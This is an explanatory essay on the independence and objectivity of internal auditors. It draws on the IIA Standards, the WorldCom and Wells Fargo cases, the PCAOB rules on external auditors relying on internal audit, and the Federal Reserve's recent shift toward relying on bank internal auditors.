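Internal audit has organisational independence when its position in the company keeps management from controlling what it examines or reports. Objectivity is an individual auditor's freedom from bias and conflicts of interest. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, cover the two under separate principles, and a company can have one without the other. Suppose the software company's audit team answers to the board, but the auditor who tests contract approvals worked in sales until the spring. The team is independent, but the auditor may be judging former colleagues or their own past work. An auditor who works for the chief financial officer may judge the revenue controls fairly, but the CFO can still cancel the audit.

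The Standards presume that auditors lack objectivity if they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. They forbid auditors to accept gifts that could impair their judgment, and warn against basing auditors' pay mainly on surveys of the managers they audit, which rewards leniency, or on the number of findings, which rewards padding. These rules can remove some reasons for bias, but nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind. Much of the evidence the IIA suggests for objectivity consists of training records and signed forms, which mainly show that auditors know the rules.

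An outside accounting firm is more independent because a partner who falls out with one client still has a job at the firm and usually has other clients. An internal auditor who falls out with the company may have to find a new employer. Good reporting arrangements reduce this risk but don't remove it, which is one reason outside auditors consider internal auditors' objectivity before relying on their work.

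### The powers that matter

The Standards divide the main powers over internal audit between the board and senior management:

| Power | Board | Senior management |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing the chief audit executive | Authorises the decision | Gives its views |
| Reviewing performance and setting pay | Gives its views | Runs the process |
| Budget and audit plan | Approves both | Helps the board provide enough resources |
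| Access to records and people | Asks about restrictions and hears unresolved disputes | Helps to keep access unrestricted |
| Audit results | Receives them, with the facts of disagreements that could impair the audit | Receives them and usually discusses disagreements first |

The board's control over the chief audit executive is weakest on pay. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), which compares the 2024 Standards with the 2017 version, shows that the 2017 version gave board approval of the chief audit executive's pay as an example of reporting to the board. The 2024 version provides only for the board's "input". A chief financial officer may therefore be able to cut the chief audit executive's bonus even without the power to dismiss them.

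Managers can restrict access without openly refusing it. The Standards count both slow delivery of information and attempts to narrow a board-approved audit as interference. If the sales director withholds the side letters, the auditors must first try to settle the matter with management. If that fails, the chief audit executive must take it to the board, though the auditors can raise the matter only if they know the side letters exist.

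Managers usually see audit findings early, and the Standards do not require that the board see them first. This lets managers correct mistakes. For example, an approval may look late only because it has the wrong date on it. But managers can also use this stage to bargain over wording. The Standards treat pressure to suppress or change a finding as a possible threat to independence, and the chief audit executive must report such incidents to the board. If the auditor agrees to drop the finding, however, the board may not hear about the dispute.

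The board's duties in the table are also easier to set aside than they look. The IIA calls them "essential conditions", but the chief audit executive may agree with the board and senior management that one is unnecessary. The chief audit executive must then document the reasons and what will compensate for the missing condition. A chief audit executive who disagrees may conclude that the function cannot conform to the Standards and record why, and an outside quality assessor can read that record. The IIA cannot force a board to do anything, so chief audit executives may have to argue for their own protection with the people who set their pay.

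### Two bosses

Most chief audit executives report functionally to the board, usually through its audit committee, and administratively to another executive. The committee approves the audit plan and budget and authorises the chief audit executive's appointment or removal. The other executive handles matters such as expenses and personnel procedures, because directors meet only a few times a year and cannot run an office. Reporting administratively to an executive can also give the chief audit executive access to senior managers and enough standing to challenge them.

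The IIA considers it leading practice for the audit chief to report administratively to the chief executive. Reporting to another senior officer may be acceptable if the company adds safeguards, but it can create a conflict of interest. If the software company's audit chief reports to the chief financial officer, every audit of revenue controls examines the boss's own department. The Standards give a similar example, in which an audit chief who reports to the chief financial officer has to audit the treasury.

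Arrangements described as "administrative" can carry considerable power. The IIA says these arrangements should be described in the charter, the document in which the board sets out internal audit's authority and role. They include the processes for reviewing the audit chief's performance and approving the audit function's budget. Directors who want to know how independent their audit chief is should read the charter and also find out who writes the chief's annual review.

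The board should also meet the chief audit executive without managers present at least once a year, and the IIA considers quarterly meetings leading practice. When meetings are regular, the auditor does not have to ask for one. If the software company's audit chief meets the committee alone every quarter, the sales director can't take a meeting as a sign that something is wrong.

### Exchange rules and the lesson of Enron

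US law protects the outside auditor's position more than the chief audit executive's. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a listed company's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The Act doesn't give the committee that responsibility for the chief audit executive.

The New York Stock Exchange partly fills this gap. Its rules require listed companies to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal control. The audit committee must help the board oversee the function's performance and must periodically hold separate meetings with the internal auditors. The exchange does not require the committee to appoint the head of internal audit. It lets companies outsource the function, but not to the firm that audits their accounts.

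Nasdaq does not require listed companies to have internal auditors. It proposed such a rule in 2013 but withdrew it within months, after companies objected to the cost.

Section 201 of the Act bars an accounting firm from doing outsourced internal audit work for a company whose accounts it audits. The energy company Enron had shown the danger of combining these roles. In the 1990s it outsourced internal audit work to Arthur Andersen, its outside auditor. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

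A firm that serves as both a company's internal and outside auditor may have to judge its own work, and a dispute with management can put two sources of income at risk. But Andersen's internal audit work for Enron was probably not the main reason the fraud succeeded. Much of the false accounting involved partnerships kept off Enron's balance sheet, and Andersen had advised on their accounting as the outside auditor. Section 201 removes one conflict of interest, but it does not stop managers from controlling an in-house internal audit team.

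### WorldCom: the auditors who reported to the finance chief

Internal auditors at WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, uncovered a fraud that their boss had directed. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, who joined WorldCom's board after the events, described the case in a report to the board, *Report of Investigation* (2003). They could not interview chief executive Bernard Ebbers, finance chief Scott Sullivan, or anyone from Andersen, WorldCom's outside auditor at the time. They relied on other witnesses and company records, but many of the records were missing or disorganized.

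From 1999 to 2002, WorldCom made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries. The entries that internal audit found concerned line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. Line costs are running expenses, which reduce profit immediately, but in 2001 and early 2002 staff recorded $3.5 billion of them as long-lasting assets on Sullivan's instructions. A company spreads the cost of such assets over several years, so this inflated reported profit. In the second quarter of 2001, WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million. Without these entries, it would have reported a loss of $401 million.

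Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported to Sullivan in most respects. Management decided whether to appoint or dismiss her, subject to the audit committee's review and concurrence. Her department mostly audited operations and left financial reporting to Andersen. It had one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies.

Managers restricted what internal audit could see. In 1999 Cooper asked for a revenue report for a project for Ebbers, and Sullivan told a colleague, "Do not give her the total picture". In July 2001 the controller, David Myers, learned that internal audit had begun reviewing line costs. He told the employee in charge of accounting system security to keep the auditors out of the part that showed head-office adjustments, and the employee did so.

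In May 2002 Cooper's team brought forward an audit of capital spending. On 29 May an employee explained a gap between two reports as "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors had apparently never heard. The prepaid capacity adjustments had been running at about $800 million a quarter. Myers suggested in emails that the audit was not worth the time. Sullivan asked Cooper to delay it until the third quarter because management had some things to "clean up" first.

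Cooper's team carried on, and one of her managers gained access to the journal entry system and quickly found the first entry, which stood out as a very large round number. Cooper had already told Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, and the lead partner at KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen. Both encouraged her to continue. On 17 June she and a colleague questioned two accounting staff, who referred them to Myers. He admitted he had no support for the entries.

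Sullivan then asked Bobbitt to wait before telling the audit committee, and Bobbitt refused. The committee met on 20 June and heard Sullivan defend the accounting. By 24 June KPMG had rejected his argument and Andersen had withdrawn its opinion on the 2001 accounts. WorldCom dismissed Sullivan and announced the next day that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of expenses.

The case shows that internal auditors can expose their own boss if they can get at the records and a director supports them, but not that reporting to the finance chief is harmless. Ebbers had resigned in April 2002 and KPMG was new, so Cooper's team may have found it easier to act that June than a year earlier. By then the fraud had been going on for three years. Many employees knew or suspected that something was wrong, but apparently none took accounting concerns to internal audit before April 2002. Some believed that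 internal audit reported directly to Sullivan and saw no point in complaining to it about him. Beresford and colleagues listed the reporting line first among four serious weaknesses of the department.

A direct line to the audit committee might not have fixed this. The committee met for only three to five hours a year and had little part in setting audit priorities. Ebbers dominated the board, a risk that AI companies under a founder's control may share. Andersen had the legal independence that Cooper's team lacked, yet it failed to find the fraud. Managers repeatedly refused Andersen access to the general ledger, the company's main accounting record, and the investigators found no evidence that Andersen told the committee. The internal auditors found the fraud partly because they gained access to the accounting system.

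### Wells Fargo: a direct line to the board

Wells Fargo's chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board committee that oversaw audit. He regularly presented to directors and, by his own account, had a department of 1,100 people. Meanwhile, under pressure from unreasonable sales targets, thousands of the bank's employees committed abuses that included opening millions of accounts without customers' permission.

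The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought a case against Julian personally in January 2020. Its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) concluded that he had known of the problem since at least 2013, when the *Los Angeles Times* published two articles about it. The decision accepted that internal audit had done enough in 2013 but found that its audits from 2014 to 2016 did not adequately cover account opening in branches, where Julian knew the abuse was happening. In 2014, for example, the department audited telephone and online sales.

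A 2015 audit of branch account opening was supposed to cover sales practices, but in October the audit department removed them from the audit's scope. Julian testified that he did not learn of this until March 2016. In November 2015 and February 2016, he still told the board's committee that the audit would cover sales practices. When the scandal broke in September 2016, he wrote to a colleague that he would like to say the department had tested for such activity, but "I don't think we did".

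Julian argued that his department had monitored the business while its controls were changing. The OCC replied that monitoring could not show whether the controls worked. It also rejected his argument that the IIA's standards were the only proper test of his conduct, and applied its own stricter rules for banks. In January 2025 it fined Julian $7 million and his deputy, Paul McLinko, $1.5 million. The OCC found that McLinko had failed to stay independent of the retail bank whose audits he oversaw.

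Both men appealed. In April 2025, before a federal court ruled, the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000. Both also accepted personal cease-and-desist orders without admitting wrongdoing, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025). Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025) reports that in October the agency also settled with a former risk officer and dropped its $10 million penalty against her.

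Julian denies that he failed in his duties. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he said the OCC had pursued him to distract from its own poor supervision. The agency admitted in 2017 that it failed to act in time on the bank's sales practices. In May 2015 one of its examiners wrote of the problem, "It is not the failure of Audit to provide satisfactory coverage." The examiner blamed management and warned that concentrating on audit gave managers a "free ride". The OCC still maintains that the evidence fully supported its case.

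The small settlements do not establish that the OCC's findings were wrong, but no independent court has tested those findings. The record supports the findings about coverage fairly strongly because it includes Julian's own email and testimony. It is weak evidence that he was not independent of managers, because it does not show that they pressed him to avoid the branches.

Wells Fargo shows that a direct line to the board is not enough if the audit is never done. The committee wanted internal audit to cover sales practices, and Julian told it that an audit would do so. The committee had no easy way of knowing that the department had changed the scope. A board can reduce this risk by requiring the audit chief to report every significant change to the plan, as the 2024 Standards do. It can also ask for the scope and test results of audits of the biggest risks. At the software company, the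 directors could not tell from a plan that lists an "audit of sales" whether anyone will look at side letters.

### Do auditors speak more freely to the audit committee?

The argument for having internal auditors report to the audit committee assumes that they will be more candid with directors than with managers. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested this in an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a hypothetical company. They varied whether the auditors reported to the audit committee or to management, and whether the risk of fraud was high or low. They also examined the effect of breaking the assessment into parts.

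The auditors rated fraud risk lower when they reported to the audit committee. They also felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the committee than to management. Supporters of reporting directly to the committee would expect the opposite.

One likely reason is that telling the committee about a high risk of fraud comes close to accusing the managers. The directors may react strongly, but it is the auditor who has to work with those managers the next day. A private warning to a manager is less dramatic, and the manager may be able to deal with the problem quietly. That helps if the manager is honest, but at WorldCom it would have meant warning Sullivan about his own fraud.

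The auditors in the experiment read a written case and had no real job at stake, and giving a lower fraud rating is not the same as hiding a known fraud. The study varied who received the assessment, but it did not test whether auditors speak more freely when the board controls their pay and dismissal. Its findings are therefore a reason to better protect auditors who report to the committee, rather than to send their reports to management. A committee could also ask for a fraud rating on every audit, so that a high rating looks less like an accusation.

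Auditors may also yield to managers without being told to. Mélanie Roussy interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public sector for a field study published in 2013, and found that they acted more as helpers and protectors of the top manager than as watchdogs. Her interviews cannot establish how common this is in listed companies. But an auditor who wants to protect the chief executive may do so whoever formally receives the report, and an organisation chart would not reveal it. This is one way capture can begin, and economists have modelled capture formally.

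Directors will rarely see management's influence in a finished report, because the auditor may have softened the finding before anyone objected. They could ask to compare a few first drafts with the final versions. If six late approvals in one regional office have become "some opportunities to improve timeliness", the audit committee should ask who changed the wording and why.

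## When an external auditor may rely on internal audit

The accounting firm that audits a company relies on internal audit when it uses internal audit's work in place of some of its own testing. Reliance keeps the company from paying twice for much the same evidence, but a softened finding in an internal audit report can mislead the firm as easily as it can mislead the audit committee. US rules permit reliance within limits that depend on who did the work and what they tested.

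### Competence, objectivity and risk

Two of the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* govern reliance at US public companies. AS 2201 covers audits of internal control, and AS 2605 covers the use of internal audit in an audit of the accounts. Both apply to a company that needs an outside attestation, because the same firm performs both audits. The firm must consider how much of other people's work to use, but it may decide to use none. It might do so because internal audit spent the year on matters unrelated to the accounts, or because checking its work would take longer than repeating the tests.

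A firm that wants to rely on internal audit first assesses the team's competence. Under AS 2605, it considers the internal auditors' education, experience and certifications, how the team plans and supervises its work, and the quality of its files. The firm can follow and check the work if the software company's file on contract approvals lists the 40 sales tested, explains how the internal auditors chose them and includes each approval, but not if the file contains only the note "40 sales tested, no significant exceptions."

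The firm also assesses the internal auditors' objectivity. It asks whether the head of internal audit reports to an officer senior enough to secure broad audit coverage and action on findings, whether they have direct access to the board or audit committee, and whether the board oversees decisions about their employment. It also checks whether the company keeps internal auditors from auditing areas where they recently worked or will soon work, or where relatives hold important posts. The firm learns much of this from past audits and conversations with managers, but it should consider testing that information. For example, the charter may give the audit committee the power to choose the head of internal audit, while the minutes show that the chief financial officer made the choice.

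Under AS 2201, the audit firm should not use the work of people with low competence or low objectivity, however strong they are in the other quality. Otherwise, the more competent and objective a team is, the more of its work the firm may use.

The external auditor must also rely less on internal audit as the risk associated with a control grows. AS 2201 defines that risk as the chance that the control does not work and that a material weakness would result. Past errors, complexity and the need for judgment raise it. Automation usually lowers it, provided the company controls who can change the software.

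AS 2605 has a similar rule for the figures in the accounts. If an amount is material and either the risk of misstatement or the subjectivity of the evidence is high, the firm cannot rely on internal audit's work alone and must do some direct testing. The standard's examples include dealings with related parties and the estimates used to value assets. For smaller amounts with low risk and little subjectivity, the firm may decide that internal audit's work makes direct testing unnecessary. The examples here are the existence of prepaid assets and additions to fixed assets.

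Staff at WorldCom disguised running costs as long-lasting assets, which is a reason not to treat those examples as a list of safe accounts. The false entries were far too large to count as less material, but an audit firm that considered only the type of account could have rated the risk as low.

### What the firm must do itself

When internal audit's work significantly affects the firm's own procedures, the firm has to evaluate that work and test some of it. It can examine items that the internal auditors examined, or similar items they did not. At the software company, it might repeat five of the 40 tests and draw five more sales from the ledger. The repeated tests would show whether the internal auditors recorded what they saw, and the new ones might show that the auditors had picked an unusually clean sample. AS 2605 leaves the number of tests to the firm's judgment.

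The firm also considers whether the scope was suitable, whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, and whether the report matches the test results. The last check should catch a report that describes six late approvals as "some opportunities to improve timeliness".

The firm must always make certain judgments itself, including how risky an account is, whether a misstatement is material, whether there has been enough testing and whether a significant estimate is reasonable. Two accounting firms can sometimes divide responsibility for an audit, but a firm cannot share it with internal auditors, because under AS 2605 responsibility for the report "rests solely with the auditor". If internal audit's tests miss a false sale and the firm relies partly on those tests to give a clean opinion, the firm is still responsible for the opinion. Investors would not normally learn from that opinion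 how much of the testing the company's own staff had done.

Even an external auditor that relies on none of internal audit's tests must review internal audit's reports on financial controls for the year and evaluate the control deficiencies described in them. A deficiency found by internal audit can therefore affect the external auditor's opinion even when the auditor gives no weight to internal audit's favorable results.

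### Finished work and direct assistance

An external audit firm can use work that internal audit has already completed for its own purposes. For example, internal audit might test 40 sales in June, and the firm might read the file in October. The firm can also ask internal auditors for direct assistance, which is work done under the firm's supervision. In that case, the firm might pick 30 contracts in October, tell an internal auditor what to look for and review the results.

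When internal auditors give the firm direct assistance, AS 2605 requires the firm to assess their competence and objectivity, and to supervise, review and test their work. The firm should explain the purpose of each procedure and tell them to bring it every significant accounting or auditing issue. Internal auditors can also assist with some work that the firm could not simply take from their completed files. For example, understanding how a sale moves through the company and where an error could enter takes so much judgment that the firm must either do the work itself or supervise internal auditors who help with it. The firm must perform other procedures without their help. When it asks a bank to confirm the company's balance, for instance, it must choose the accounts, send the request and receive the reply itself.

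Supervising internal auditors gives the external audit firm more control over their tests, but the company still employs them. If an internal auditor has to list every side letter in the sales office and leaves one out, a supervisor who reviews only the list will not notice.

ISA 610, the international standard that auditors in many other countries follow, adds a third condition to competence and objectivity. Internal audit must work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control. The PCAOB considers audit programmes, supervision and files as part of competence, so the two sets of rules differ less than the third condition suggests. *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, a US standard for audits outside the PCAOB's rules, also treats finished work and direct assistance separately.

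ISA 610 is stricter than the PCAOB's rules on direct assistance. Internal auditors may not perform procedures that require significant audit judgments or check work they took part in. In higher-risk areas, they may not help with tasks that need more than limited judgment. Before they start, the company must agree in writing not to interfere, and the internal auditors must agree in writing to keep confidential any matters the audit firm specifies and to report any threat to their objectivity.

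The UK's Financial Reporting Council went further and banned direct assistance for financial periods ending on or after 15 June 2014, because an audit team has to be independent of the company and the company employs the internal auditors. UK firms may still use work that internal auditors have already finished. This is a little odd, because a firm may use a test that it neither designed nor watched but may not have the same person repeat the test under its supervision. The ban makes more sense as protection for the audit team, since a firm that needs five of the client's employees to finish the audit on time may hesitate to challenge their work.

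### Four controls at the software company

Suppose the software company's internal auditors are competent and have tested four controls. In one version of the company, the chief audit executive reports to the audit committee, which authorises their appointment and approves their budget. In the other, the same person reports to the chief financial officer, who sets their bonus, but still presents to the committee every quarter. The firm rates the team's objectivity as high in the first version and moderate in the second. It might then use internal audit's testing as follows:

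| Control | Risk and judgment | Audit chief reports to audit committee | Audit chief reports to finance chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software matches supplier invoices to orders and deliveries | Low risk, almost no judgment | Use most of it | Use some of it |
| Finance reconciles the cash ledger with bank statements each month | Fairly low risk, little judgment | Use most of it | Use a little |
| Managers approve sales contracts | High risk, little judgment | Use some of it | Use none |
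| Finance chief reviews year-end estimates | High risk, much judgment | Use as background only | Use none |

The PCAOB publishes no such grid, and another firm could reasonably differ by a step in some of the cells.

The invoice match is the easiest case. The software applies the same rule to every invoice, so a few test invoices can show how it behaves: a correct one, one with the wrong price, and one for goods that never arrived. Internal audit has run all three and checked who can change the settings. If internal audit reports to the committee, the firm might itself repeat the wrong-price test and test access to the settings, then accept the rest of internal audit's work. If internal audit reports to the finance chief, the firm can easily run all three tests itself and still use internal audit's record of changes to the software after retesting a few of those changes.

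Internal audit has tested the bank reconciliation for four of the 12 months. Bank statements come from outside the company, so they are hard to fake and easy to compare with the ledger. If internal audit reports to the audit committee, the external auditor could re-perform the test for one of those four months, test one month that internal audit did not, and accept internal audit's results for the remaining three. But the accountants who prepare the reconciliations work for the finance chief. If internal audit does too, the external auditor should test perhaps four months itself and treat internal audit's results as modest extra support.

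The contract approvals have a higher risk because a false sale inflates revenue and the salespeople earn commission. Auditing standards also require the firm to presume a risk of fraud in revenue. But checking whether an approval predates the booking takes little judgment, so some reliance on internal audit is reasonable. If the firm would otherwise have tested 40 sales, it might test 25 and use internal audit's results for the other 15. It should choose the sales it tests itself from the regional office where internal audit found six late approvals.

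If internal audit reports to the finance chief, the firm should test all 40 itself, because the finance chief answers for the revenue figure. The firm should still take the six late approvals seriously. An internal auditor has little reason to invent a fault in the boss's department, and AS 2201 notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control fails than that it works.

The external auditor can rely on internal audit for almost none of the testing of the finance chief's review of estimates. If the company expected customers to leave $9 million of their bills unpaid and the true figure was $13 million, the error would be material. A signature on the estimate doesn't prove that the finance chief questioned it, and they may have wanted a low figure to raise profit. The auditor has to find out what the finance chief looked at and why they accepted the estimate.

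An internal audit team that reports to the audit committee can help by comparing earlier estimates with what customers eventually failed to pay, and the external auditor can check that comparison. A team that reports to the finance chief would be judging its boss's decision.

The reporting line therefore matters most for the reconciliation and the contract approvals, and makes little difference to the estimates, which the firm would examine itself in either case. If the finance chief could also dismiss the audit chief, and the committee never met the audit chief, the firm might rate their objectivity as low. AS 2201 would then bar the firm from using the team's work on any of the four controls, even the invoice match.

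### From the 2004 standard to the 2012 inspection report

The rules were tighter in the first years of Sarbanes-Oxley attestation. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, issued in 2004, stressed that the auditor's report gives investors and others "important assurance" about the company's financial reporting. It required the audit firm's own work to provide the principal evidence for its opinion on the controls. The firm had to do walkthroughs itself and could not use other people's work to reduce its testing of the control environment, which includes the attitudes and integrity of top management. At the software company, the firm could have used internal audit's tests of the invoice match, but only if its own work still provided most of the evidence overall.

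After companies complained about the cost, the PCAOB replaced the standard with *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), which applied to financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. The new standard dropped the principal-evidence rule, under which the firm had to consider whether its own work outweighed everyone else's. Instead, the firm had to assess how risky each control was and how good the people who tested it were. The standard also let internal auditors help with walkthroughs under the firm's supervision. AS 2201 is the same standard under a newer number, with later amendments.

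The change let firms rely more on the work of others, which also increased the risk of misjudgment. IIA Netherlands' *The PCAOB monitores compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5* reports that inspectors who reviewed the first year of audits under the new standard were generally positive but found some fault with how firms used others to test controls.

In December 2012, the PCAOB published a tougher report on 309 audits of internal control by large US firms, which it had inspected in 2010. In 46 of them (15%), the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion on the controls. In 39 of those 46, it had also not gathered enough for its opinion on the accounts. The inspectors identified firms' failure to do enough work before using other people's tests as one of the six most pervasive problems.

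The 15% covers every kind of failure, including poor testing by the firms themselves, so it does not show how many of the 46 bad audits resulted from over-reliance on internal audit. Inspectors also tend to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits may have been lower, and an opinion may have been right even if the firm lacked the evidence to support it. Still, the report gave firms a strong reason to be cautious, because a firm that relies too much on internal audit may have to defend its files to the regulator, whereas relying too little may annoy the client with a higher bill.

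### The IIA's case for a new AS 2605

The main text of AS 2605 took effect in 1991, before Sarbanes-Oxley, and a footnote still refers to the General Accounting Office, which Congress renamed in 2004. The IIA thinks the standard leaves too much to the individual firm, and argues in a paper that firms should measure internal auditors' competence and objectivity against "one criterion", conformance with the IIA's own Global Internal Audit Standards.

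At present, the firm's first inquiries include asking managers and internal auditors about the internal audit function's status, plans, standards and access to records. The IIA's most important proposal is that the firm should also ordinarily make sure the function has passed an external quality assessment, which the Standards require at least every five years. AS 2605 already lets the firm consider a recent review of this kind, so the change would make an optional step close to a requirement.

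The IIA would also reorder AS 2605's questions about objectivity so that the board comes before the officer to whom the audit chief reports. It thinks the existing order misrepresents the profession, because its Standards have the audit chief report directly to the board and only administratively to an officer. It would add the word "administratively" to the question about the officer. It also proposes naming its own Certified Internal Auditor credential and the Certified Public Accountant licence as examples of relevant qualifications.

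A common measure would help a firm that audits 50 companies with 50 different internal audit teams. It would also give companies a reason to pay for quality assessments. But a pass in 2022 is little evidence of how well someone tested contract approvals in 2026. The Standards also allow a self-assessment that an independent evaluator reviews, which is weaker evidence than a full outside assessment. And an audit chief can formally report to the board while the finance chief sets their bonus. The firm would still need to check all this, so the assessment works better as a starting point than as the only criterion. The IIA also has an interest in the outcome, since it writes the Standards and awards the credential.

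The PCAOB's standards for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 contain none of the changes the IIA requested. An amendment to AS 2201, effective 15 December 2026, changes a paragraph on planning and adds a new one, but does not change the rules on using other people's work. In March 2026, the IIA made a wider request to Congress to write internal audit into the Act.

### Research on the reliance decision

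Krishnamoorthy (2002) used probability theory to model how an external auditor should combine evidence about internal auditors' competence, objectivity and quality of work. No factor was always the most important, because the weight of each depended on the other two and on whether the evidence about them agreed.

A much simpler calculation than Krishnamoorthy's shows why the factors interact. Let *c* be the chance that internal auditors notice a failed control and *o* the chance that they report it once they have noticed. A failed control then gets a clean report with probability 1 − *c* × *o*. Suppose that one control in five has failed and that working controls always get clean reports:

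| Chance of noticing (*c*) | Chance of reporting (*o*) | Chance that a control with a clean report has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 50% | 11.1% |

When internal auditors report only half of the faults they find, making them perfect at finding faults barely makes a clean report more reliable. This supports the PCAOB's refusal to let high competence make up for low objectivity. An adverse report, however, is reliable whatever the values of *c* and *o*, as long as the auditors never invent faults. The firm should therefore take a report of six late approvals seriously, even from a team that works for the finance chief.

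Companies can weaken internal audit's objectivity without changing its reporting line. Many use internal audit as a training ground, where future managers spend two or three years before moving into the business. An internal auditor who hopes to join the finance department next year has a reason not to embarrass it. Messier, Reynolds, Simon and Wood (2011) found that companies that used internal audit this way paid higher fees to their outside auditors. In an accompanying experiment, outside auditors rated internal auditors from such companies as less objective, but no less competent, than others.

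Companies that run training programmes may be harder to audit in other ways, which could also explain the fee result. The experiment makes it more plausible that doubts about objectivity are part of the cause. It does not show that the trainees did worse work, and a company may still gain from having managers who once tested controls. The software company could reduce these doubts by not letting trainees audit a department they are due to join. Under AS 2605, audit firms should check for such a policy.

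How much external auditors rely on internal audit also seems to depend on who employs the internal auditors. In an experiment by Glover, Prawitt and Wood (2008), external auditors relied more on an outsourced internal audit team than on an in-house one when the underlying risk was high.

Evidence is mixed on whether internal audit lowers external audit fees. Felix, Gramling and Maletta (2001) found that large US companies paid lower fees when internal audit contributed more to the external audit, and Abbott, Parker and Peters (2012) also linked internal auditors' help to lower fees. But Goodwin-Stewart and Kent (2006) found that Australian companies that used internal audit paid higher fees. The US studies measured how much internal auditors helped with the external audit, while the Australian study measured companies' use of internal audit in general. Boards that care a lot about controls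 may buy more of both kinds of audit, which would hide any saving.

Lower fees would not be enough to show that reliance is wise. If internal auditors spend 500 hours on tests for the accounting firm, the company saves on the firm's bill but loses 500 hours of other internal audit work. The fee also doesn't measure whether the combined testing was good enough.

### Bank examiners and the same choice

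US bank supervisors must also decide when to trust a bank's internal auditors, although they do not give opinions on accounts. If examiners find a serious fault, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank must fix the fault. Someone then has to verify the fix.

The Federal Reserve has shifted more of this checking to internal audit. In October 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) told examiners not to duplicate a bank's validation of a repair unless they had rated its internal audit unsatisfactory. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that memo in April 2026. Examiners must now assess internal audit's validation and rely on it if it is satisfactory. They may validate the repair themselves only if supervisory staff have found internal audit ineffective or unsatisfactory,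 if the bank has no internal audit function, or if internal audit has not validated the repair. The policy also covers formal enforcement actions.

Under the April memo, examiners are also to close a finding as soon as the bank has fully fixed the fault, without testing whether the repair lasts. If it doesn't last, they are to issue a new finding or take stronger action. If a bank finds a fault itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will by default make a non-binding observation instead of a formal finding. That gives managers a reason to welcome internal auditors who find faults early, though the bank is then under no formal order to finish the repair.

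The OCC, which brought the Wells Fargo cases, also allows some reliance on internal audit. Its manual for examiners, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), revised in August, requires them to determine that the bank has taken the expected corrective action and that the action works before they close a finding, and allows them to rely on internal audit in that process.

Supporters of the Fed's policy can point to delays by its examiners. In a July 2026 report, the Fed's inspector general considered it untimely to close findings several months after banks had submitted evidence of their repairs (Federal Reserve OIG 2026). But according to the report, the delays occurred mainly because staff waited for the next annual review of several banks together before finishing their work. The Fed could end that wait without giving up its own tests.

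Soon after the first memo, Fed governor Michael Barr objected in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025) that internal audit would "essentially displace validation by Federal Reserve examiners". He noted that the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had sometimes closed findings on the word of the companies' internal auditors. In 2018 its inspector general warned that doing so "without a predicate supervisory conclusion" could impair the regulator's assessments. Barr added that the Fed would not apply the policy to consumer compliance.

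In March, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported that risk managers had similar worries. They warned that the US was substituting auditors for supervisors and that this could compromise independence. An internal auditor who can release the bank from a regulator's order is under more pressure from managers than one who only advises the board, because managers may want the order lifted by a certain date and now need the auditor's signature.

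The April memo partly addresses Barr's objection, because examiners have to assess each validation, not just internal audit's general rating. The comparison with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is also imperfect, since the Fed does set conditions for relying on internal audit. But examiners need time and skill to apply those conditions well, and Barr said the Fed planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by 30% by the end of 2026.

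Another difference between the Fed's policy and the PCAOB's rules supports Barr. An accounting firm must do more of its own testing as the risk grows, and must retest some of the internal audit work that significantly affects its audit. The Fed's examiners, however, are to rely on internal audit to confirm the repair of faults serious enough to need a formal finding or an enforcement action. Repeating even a few of internal audit's tests would help them check whether a fault had been fixed. The April memo forbids "duplicative validations" in most cases, but doesn't specify whether a small retest would count as one.

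## How much assurance internal audit adds

An accounting firm or bank examiner that relies on internal audit saves time but is less likely to catch faults that internal audit missed. How much less likely depends on how often each checker misses a fault and whether the checkers tend to miss the same ones.

### An illustration with three layers

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose a group of companies has 100 serious control weaknesses, and management's self-assessments miss 40 of them. Internal auditors find half of those, which leaves 20. The outside auditors do their own tests and find half of those 20, so 10 of the original 100 go undetected.

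If managers have captured internal audit, it finds nothing that they missed. The outside auditors then start with 40 undetected weaknesses and miss 20. The result is the same if internal audit is honest but the outside auditors rely on it entirely, because they find nothing that it missed. If internal audit is captured and the outside auditors rely on it entirely, all 40 remain undetected, the same number as with self-assessment alone, even though the companies are paying for three checks.

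| | Outside auditor does its own tests | Outside auditor relies entirely on internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest internal audit | 10% escape | 20% escape |
| Captured internal audit | 20% escape | 40% escape |
| No internal audit | 20% escape | Not possible |

If the outside auditor relies entirely on an honest internal audit function, that function does not increase the number of weaknesses found, because its tests only replace the outside auditor's, perhaps at a lower price. A captured function that the outside auditor trusts is worse than none, because it doubles the share of weaknesses that go undetected.

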